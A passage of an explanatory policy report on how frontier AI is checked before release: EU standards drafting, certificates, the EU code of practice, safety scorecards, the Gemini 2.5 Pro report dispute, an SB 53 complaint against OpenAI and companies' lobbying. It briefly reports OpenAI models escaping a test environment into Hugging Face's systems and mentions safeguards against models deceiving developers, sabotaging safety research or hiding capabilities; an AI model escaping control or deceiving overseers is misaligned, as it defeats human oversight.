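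The Commission argued that a draft standard is not law until the Commission cites the finished version, so the court's rulings do not open the drafting process to the public. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standards drafting, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that makes AI. This is a good reason not to adopt all of those rules, but naming experts' employers would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect the standards bodies' business model.

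On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. Although the campaigners lost the formal case, the decision officially recognised that openness matters in drafting these standards.

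### What existing certificates cover

Companies already have many standards to choose from. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, refers to a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and says firms are unsure which to follow. Three of the best-known sources of standards differ in what they let a company claim.

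ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards organisations, covers an organisation's system for managing AI. An auditor can certify that a company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. For the car seat maker, the equivalent would be a certificate for its quality department, which an auditor could award without crash-testing a seat.

The standard led to a long dispute in JTC 21. According to an expert quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed for it to serve as the quality management standard under the AI Act. The standard's editor, a Microsoft employee, was also editing the European text. Opponents objected that the standard covers organisations while the Act covers products, and that it defines risk as risk to the organisation. Under that definition, a company could weigh the harm its hiring software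 does to applicants against its own profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for this purpose, and the committee agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fitted.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage risks. It offers no certification, and NIST does not check who follows it, so a company that says it is "aligned" with the framework is relying on its own assessment. Such documents can still acquire legal weight. Colorado's original AI act would have let companies cite either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence.

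The engineering association IEEE publishes standards on ethics, including one for considering ethical concerns during design and another on algorithmic bias. Both mostly describe a process. IEEE also runs a certification programme in which assessors examine a system for qualities such as transparency, accountability and bias. This comes closer to checking the product, but the certificate covers only the criteria chosen for that system and its use, and does not establish that a frontier model is safe to release.

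### Late standards and a later law

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed JTC 21's work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but it had not cited any under the AI Act by the time of its February 2026 reply. It said it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gap.

EU lawmakers then postponed the deadlines through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The National Law Review reports that rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and policing, will apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

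European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, had opposed the simplification plans since the Commission proposed them in November 2025, which it saw as a retreat from protections already won. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessive but also criticises the changes, calling them more cosmetic than real because the EU had only given itself more time.

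Companies can reasonably complain about having to obey requirements that nobody has yet explained. But moving the deadline also lets companies gain from slow drafting, and many of the drafters come from companies the rules affect. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology firms of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and a dispute over a badly fitting standard would have taken time even if everyone had argued in good faith. Either way, the effect on a job applicant is the same, since the software's maker has 16 more months before the Act requires it to assess the system.

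Parts of the package help the ethics groups' cause. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could reduce the gaps in data on race and sex that undermined many of New York's audits. The package also bans some uses of AI, including systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

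Standards for general-purpose models would have come too late, so the Act provided for a code of practice that developers could sign to show compliance. Independent chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

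Outside assessment before release was perhaps the most disputed measure. In March 2025, as the last round of drafting began, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for it in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They noted that the EU already requires outside assessors for syringes and boilers, and compared internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams. They added that a carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small European firm building on an American model has to accept whatever the developer offers. One independent assessment of the model would save each of these firms from having to check it.

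The industry objected, and there were few qualified assessors. Soder and Oueslati proposed making outside assessment the rule, exempting only developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a suitable assessor. They also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors, and governments to help pay for a market in assessment.

The final code, published in July 2025, included much of this. It made independent evaluation the default but exempted developers that had looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. It also exempted models similarly safe to earlier ones, and this exemption could matter more. Developers release many models as improvements on earlier ones, so a generous reading of "similarly safe" would exempt a large share of them. Soder and Oueslati had described an outside review of the developer's risk management as well as tests of the model. The code leaves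 that review largely to the AI Office.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick notes that the July amendments, which delayed the high-risk rules, expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

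If the hypothetical company whose model could help make a biological weapon had signed the code, outside evaluators would normally have tested the model, and the AI Office would have had a report on the remaining risk before the European launch. The Commission could also restrict the model and fine a company of that size up to about $60 million, which is 60 times California's maximum for a single violation. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it does not cover an escape from an internal test environment, like the one at OpenAI in July. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how the Commission will deal with that argument or with the exemption for similar models.

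### The proposed industry body

In the United States, several AI companies have proposed a standards body of their own, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for firms that sell securities. Finra's members fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Thomas (2026), who had suggested an AI version in April, describes how quickly the idea spread. Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. In July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for such a body in an essay and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised his recommendations. By September, Google,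 OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review models. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and companies would pay for the staff and computing. The main attraction is that such a body could pay higher salaries than a government agency with CAISI's budget, and could change its tests without waiting for Congress.

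The companies' proposals differ. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's proposal with Dario Amodei's call for a government veto that would apply from the first day. Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

The advocates who wrote to the Senate in September put government-set standards first among their demands. They did so partly because they object to voluntary schemes and partly because they do not trust companies to write rules that would cost those companies money. The appliance and lift committees give them some grounds for that distrust. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the interest in outside testing but told Rubio-Licht that testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. Testers also need agreed measurements, someone outside the company to report a model's failures to,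 and a rule that the company must fix them.

But the letter's demand for government standards needs more detail. European standards under the AI Act start with a government request and end with a government review, but company employees do much of the writing. An American agency with too few experts could end up with a similar arrangement. To avoid this, it would need enough staff to write the first draft itself and a rule requiring commenters to name their employer or client.

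Finra is also stronger than the comparison suggests. Most firms that sell securities to the public must belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. It has more than 3,000 members, so it does not depend on any one of them. An AI body, like the auditors of frontier models, would depend on a handful of developers. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews, which might later become a condition of selling a model.

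## Holding companies to their own promises

AI companies have made many voluntary promises about safety, and some campaigners focus on checking whether the companies keep them. These campaigners record what a company has promised, compare that with what it does at its next release, and publicise any gap through a score, an open letter or a complaint to a regulator. The method is inexpensive and needs no new law, and a company cannot easily call its own standard unreasonable. However, the method is limited by how much the company chose to promise and how clearly.

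### The Seoul commitments

Many of these checks rely on commitments that sixteen companies accepted on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai).

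The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Each company would also set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and explain how it had chosen them. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies had voluntarily promised much of what SB 1047 would have required by law in California, but Newsom vetoed that bill four months later.

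They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried it out. Paragraph VIII, which became important in the dispute with Google, commits each company to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help assess the risks of its models.

Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it gave an evaluator's findings appropriate weight. Under the commitments, companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they have no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

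When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, rated the sixteen companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

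### How the AI Safety Index works

The index, now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies on much more than their Seoul promises. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Six indicators cover risk assessment, including whether outside experts can test a model before its release and whether anyone independent reviews the company's own tests. Nine cover current harms, including the company's scores on public tests of safety and its record of serious incidents. Safety frameworks, governance, and plans for controlling far more capable systems have four indicators each, and information sharing has ten.

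For the July 2026 edition, the staff gathered evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Robert Trager of Oxford University and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Each reviewer read the evidence in the domains they knew best, decided which indicators mattered most and gave every company a letter grade. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the four indicators on controlling future systems count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

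| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
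| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numbers are more informative than the letters because the institute rounds down. A C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 and fell from the C+ it had earned in the previous edition, although one sentence of the institute's report still gives it a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by 0.2 and the overall score by about 0.03, enough to restore the old grade. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral is far too large for one reviewer's grade to explain.

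The comments on risk assessment are the most relevant to checks before release. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the flagship model under review. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. Campaigners want to prevent this by requiring checks before internal deployment.

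### What the scores measure

The index mainly measures what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. If two companies run identical tests and only one publishes the results, that company will probably get the better grade. The institute also leaves out spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. The domain on current harms measures the products more directly, since it includes test scores and incidents, but one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

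The institute also campaigns. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed its 2025 statement against superintelligence, and another records whether the company answered its survey. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, these two would make up only a thirtieth of the overall score, but they reward agreement and cooperation with the institute more than safety. Revanur's organisation sponsored SB 53, which regulates several of the companies she graded. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners on the panel marked more harshly than the professors.

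SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. It looks at how well a company identifies risks, turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute borrowed these four headings and drew on SaferAI's evidence for its own domain on frameworks, but left the grading to its reviewers. SaferAI's narrower method can show whether a framework is a good plan, but not whether the company follows it.

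The Midas Project's tracker instead checks whether companies keep their own promises. A company that promised little and did it would draw little criticism from such a tracker, but SaferAI would mark its framework down. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen companies at Seoul, so it made no promise there, yet it fails the index. The ratings are more useful to campaigners who want better rules, while the tracker would be more useful to a regulator looking for a violation.

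Little evidence shows that these scores have made companies safer. *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*, an IEEE Spectrum article on the first index in 2024, reported a C for Anthropic and D+ or lower for the other five companies. OpenAI and Google now have a C, but the institute has since changed its indicators and some of its reviewers, so the rise may not reflect better conduct. Several companies have published fuller safety frameworks, which the institute itself links to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The survey has revealed some information that companies had not published, including details of whistleblowing policies, but companies can ignore it, as xAI did for the first time in 2026.

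The leading companies have retreated from their most important promise. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, although a company could say it had publicly explained its change of approach, as the text allows. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

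### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on industry tests by "meaningful margins". It published no safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined it. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models.

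Google's first defence was that the model was "experimental". Its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company used such limited releases to collect feedback, and would publish its test results when the model went into full production. But days earlier Google had made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

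Google published a short report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and replaced it on 28 April with a 17-page document. The new version reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, took up the case. It organised a protest for 30 June, and its volunteers emailed their members of Parliament. On 29 August it published PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which lists 63 signatories from the British Parliament and the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the children's rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

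The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". They demanded that it treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their work.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a company statement that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had given the model to the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March.

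Some of the charges against Google are stronger than others. If Google tested the model before release, as it claims, it met the basic duty to assess risks first. The Seoul text called for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and set no deadline for a report. Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* alleges a violation only of the "spirit" of that commitment. The letter also makes Google look slightly worse than it was, because it says that only a minimal report appeared "a month later" and omits the longer one of 28 April.

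The charge under paragraph VIII is much stronger. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved in assessing its models, and for five months it did not say whether they had been involved with this one. Google could argue that the paragraph requires only a general explanation, not one for every model. That would be a narrow reading of a promise about transparency, and Google did not make this argument in its replies.

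The campaigners got an answer to their question about the testers, the clearest effect of any campaign described so far in this section, but no promise to meet their three demands. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its next major model, Gemini 3, and announced an expanded partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. This met part of the third demand, but Google did not connect it with the letter and could have had other reasons.

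Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, as late as Google's first report, and issued none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". By late August xAI had still published no safety report on Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. He concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) described the companies' closer relations with government testers as part of an effort to prevent strict British and American rules.

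### The 2023 complaint about GPT-4

On 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The Center, a nonprofit founded by Marc Rotenberg after he left EPIC, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, stop further commercial releases of its GPT models, and require independent assessments before any future release.

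No American law required a safety check on GPT-4, so the centre relied on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The centre argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety, and that it fell short of the FTC's guidance that AI products should be transparent, fair and accountable.

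Much of its evidence came from OpenAI, which had described many of GPT-4's faults in a report published with the model. This made the facts hard to dispute but weakened the claim of deception, since OpenAI had disclosed the faults to anyone who read the report. Using the report as evidence also gave other companies a reason to disclose less.

In July 2023 news organisations reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, covering its data security and its chatbot's false statements about people. Sam Altman said he was confident that the company followed the law and that it would cooperate. The complaint may have contributed to the investigation, but the FTC did not say so. The complaint did not stop OpenAI from releasing more models, and people who complain to the FTC have no right to a decision.

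### When a broken promise becomes a violation

Laws that require companies to publish their safety policies, such as California's SB 53, give campaigners a more direct route, because a company can be accused of breaking the law if it doesn't follow what it wrote on its own website. Campaigners no longer have to show that a practice was unfair or that consumers were misled. But they cannot sue, so they have to persuade the attorney general to do so.

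SB 53 would have made Google's delay over Gemini harder to defend, because the law now requires a summary of the risk assessment, including the role of outside evaluators, by the time a model is deployed. Google might still have argued that the release was "experimental", since the law does not treat a model as deployed when outsiders are given it mainly for development or evaluation. But Google would have had trouble applying that exception to a free product with hundreds of millions of potential users.

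The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under the law in February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

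OpenAI said that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

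The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world in tests of how long a task AI can complete alone. OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", but it also describes a user steering the model as it works, which is not the same as working alone.

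Nathan Calvin of Encode said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which gives the campaigners' reading some independent support. Whatever the original wording meant, OpenAI could legally have amended the framework before the release. Clarifying a safety promise in the release documents for the model it restricts is a poor substitute, because the company then interprets its own rule when it has most to gain from a lenient reading.

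The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or public finding appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

The law may also give companies a reason to promise less. The Midas Project had something to enforce because OpenAI's framework tied a named risk level to named safeguards. If a company promises only "appropriate measures", it is much harder to show that it broke its promise. Companies can also choose how serious a danger their promises address. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas California's definition of a catastrophe starts at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI says its safeguards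 also cover many lesser harms.

Scorecards, by contrast, encourage companies to set measurable thresholds, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers mark them down for thresholds that nobody can measure. A company choosing its words now has to weigh a better grade against a greater risk of a lawsuit, which could cost it more than a low grade would.

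## Companies as opponents, allies and donors

AI companies also try to shape the laws that might replace their voluntary promises. Trade associations and investors oppose most state rules, while some laboratories have endorsed particular bills or sent lawmakers their own proposals. A company can take more than one of these positions at once. For example, OpenAI backed SB 813, California's law on recognising auditors, while two associations it belongs to, TechNet and BSA, lobbied against the bill.

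### What the opponents want

The associations object mainly to different rules in each state, and rarely oppose all regulation. Their members sell the same product across the country, so a single set of rules would save them money, and weak rules would save them the most. When legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, TechNet said the country needed a federal framework for evaluating national security risks, and praised the sponsors' earlier draft as a constructive starting point.

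Investors have a further interest, because a venture capital firm such as Andreessen Horowitz makes its money from companies that grow quickly, and a check that delays a release can also delay its profits. The usual public argument is that checks burden small companies. Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects to Illinois's SB 315 on the grounds that nobody has the infrastructure to audit frontier developers credibly. That worry is reasonable but odd for a group that speaks for start-ups, since the audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

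The large laboratories also belong to groups that lobby for the whole industry. Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as founders of one such group, AI Progress. A company's endorsement of a bill therefore does not fully show what it is paying lobbyists to say.

### Anthropic's changing position

In March 2024 Anthropic published an essay that called for outside organisations, including governments, to test the most powerful models. Four months later it asked California to remove most of the enforcement that SB 1047 allowed before any harm occurred. In 2025 it focused on disclosure. In a June 2025 newspaper essay, Dario Amodei asked Congress to write transparency rules instead of freezing state AI laws for ten years (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). Anthropic then endorsed SB 53 and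 was the only major laboratory to do so, according to Terms.Law (2026).

A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had settled for disclosure. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless work and missed the main risks. Citing Anthropic's own safety policy as an example, he argued that a company with a fixed list of requirements could easily devote 95% of its compliance effort to items that turned out to matter very little.

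This is a good argument against writing detailed rules too early. It is a less convincing argument for disclosure instead of outside testing, because outside testing is one way to find out what form the dangers take.

Amodei wrote in his essay that the time had come "to go beyond transparency". His main reason was that the hacking ability of Mythos, Anthropic's own model, had shown that the risks were real. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outsider would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, and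 he thought stricter rules might be necessary if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

Amodei claimed some credit for existing state laws, including New York's RAISE Act. The legislature originally passed a version with a release prohibition, and Anthropic complained at the time that key definitions were too broad or unclear. The version that replaced it does not include the prohibition.

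Anthropic had commercial reasons to want a settled federal process. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Within days of the essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). This experience of a government that could stop a model without clear rules probably influenced the bill Anthropic drafted next.

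### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic at first defended it. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) said the bill represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies". The bill was weaker than Amodei's essay in two important ways.

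| | Amodei's essay, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a model | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register and certify themselves | Private organisations that the government licenses |
| Who can block a release | The government | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | The commerce secretary, by temporary order |
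| State laws on frontier safety | Not discussed | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overridden on the same subjects |

The draft set a high bar for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that there had to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

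Advocates objected to several parts of the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and focused his criticism on the court. Hashim explained that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

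The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Congress would have had to pass another law to strengthen the rules, and the states could not have filled the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, argued that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

If an evaluator discovered before launch that the hypothetical company's model could help make a biological weapon, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Officials would then have to prepare a detailed case and persuade a judge. The company's lawyers could argue that the danger was not imminent because nobody was known to be planning an attack. They could make the same argument under the July version of FRONTIER, but the commerce secretary could keep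 the model off the market for up to 45 days in the meantime.

Advocates were therefore right that the draft was weaker than FRONTIER. They also claimed that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, which depends partly on how it would affect other federal powers. Stanciuc reported that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because export controls are the only power officials have so far used to suspend access to a frontier model.

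Cimino replied within days of the leak, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. He described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's ideas for a small number of congressional offices, which did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the part on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the court's role because the power to halt a model could be abused, but accepted that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used".

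Mowshowitz answered that officials should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, since some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. This seems the better arrangement for the worst dangers. Anthropic's fear that officials will act arbitrarily is reasonable after what happened to Fable 5, but a quick hearing after the order would address it. The July version of FRONTIER provided for one. Aviation works similarly: the FAA can ground an unsafe aircraft immediately, and the owner can appeal afterwards to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board.

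Hashim also found parts of the draft better than FRONTIER, including its provisions on company security and automated AI research. In December Amodei said that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He added that some congressional offices had asked for it. A company's draft can matter even if nobody introduces it as a bill, because legislative staff are short of technical expertise and may copy from a text they already have.

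Anthropic can also affect a bill by disagreeing with it. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a Senate bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold.

### OpenAI and matching state laws

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. In March 2025 it proposed to the Trump administration that companies volunteer their models for federal review in return for protection from state rules on frontier model security (Insurance Journal, 2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff".

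Congress did not give the industry preemption, so OpenAI turned to the states. In an interview with Politico that Encode reposted, Lehane called the new plan "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough large states passed laws that mirrored one another, they would create a national standard without Congress. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said those laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He argued that a patchwork of laws would confuse consumers and take engineers away from safety work. He also warned states against "mission creep", meaning managing national security risks or doing highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

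Terms.Law describes Anthropic's state strategy as a ratchet, in which each state asks for more than the last. After California's SB 53, Anthropic supported the audit in Illinois and then a Massachusetts proposal that would require leading companies to engage independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's approach treats the California law as a minimum for other states to exceed, while OpenAI's treats it as closer to a template, so that a state going much further causes the problem OpenAI's plan is meant to solve.

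Matching other states' laws can weaken a bill, as it did in New York. OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to bring the state's bill into line with California's, according to Terms.Law, and the version she negotiated removed the release prohibition. Hochul had other reasons to want a compromise, so OpenAI's pressure may not have been decisive. In Illinois, however, OpenAI supported stricter rules than those in the weakest state law. It backed SB 315, which includes a yearly audit, and in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, it presented the audit as the law's most significant advance.

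OpenAI was more guarded about federal legislation. In July 2026 Lehane said many provisions of Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft were "worthy of support", but he said this eight days before they introduced the FRONTIER Act and did not commit OpenAI to the finished bill. The draft's preemption of state laws also fitted what OpenAI had wanted in 2025.

OpenAI's public support for safety rules became stronger after its models escaped into Hugging Face's systems that July. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company also endorsed several California bills, including one on AI-driven biological threats. Forkast linked the endorsements to the Hugging Face incident, which is plausible, though OpenAI had backed the Illinois audit before the incident. OpenAI's federal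 blueprint from June would still not let government testers block a release.

### The 2025 subpoenas

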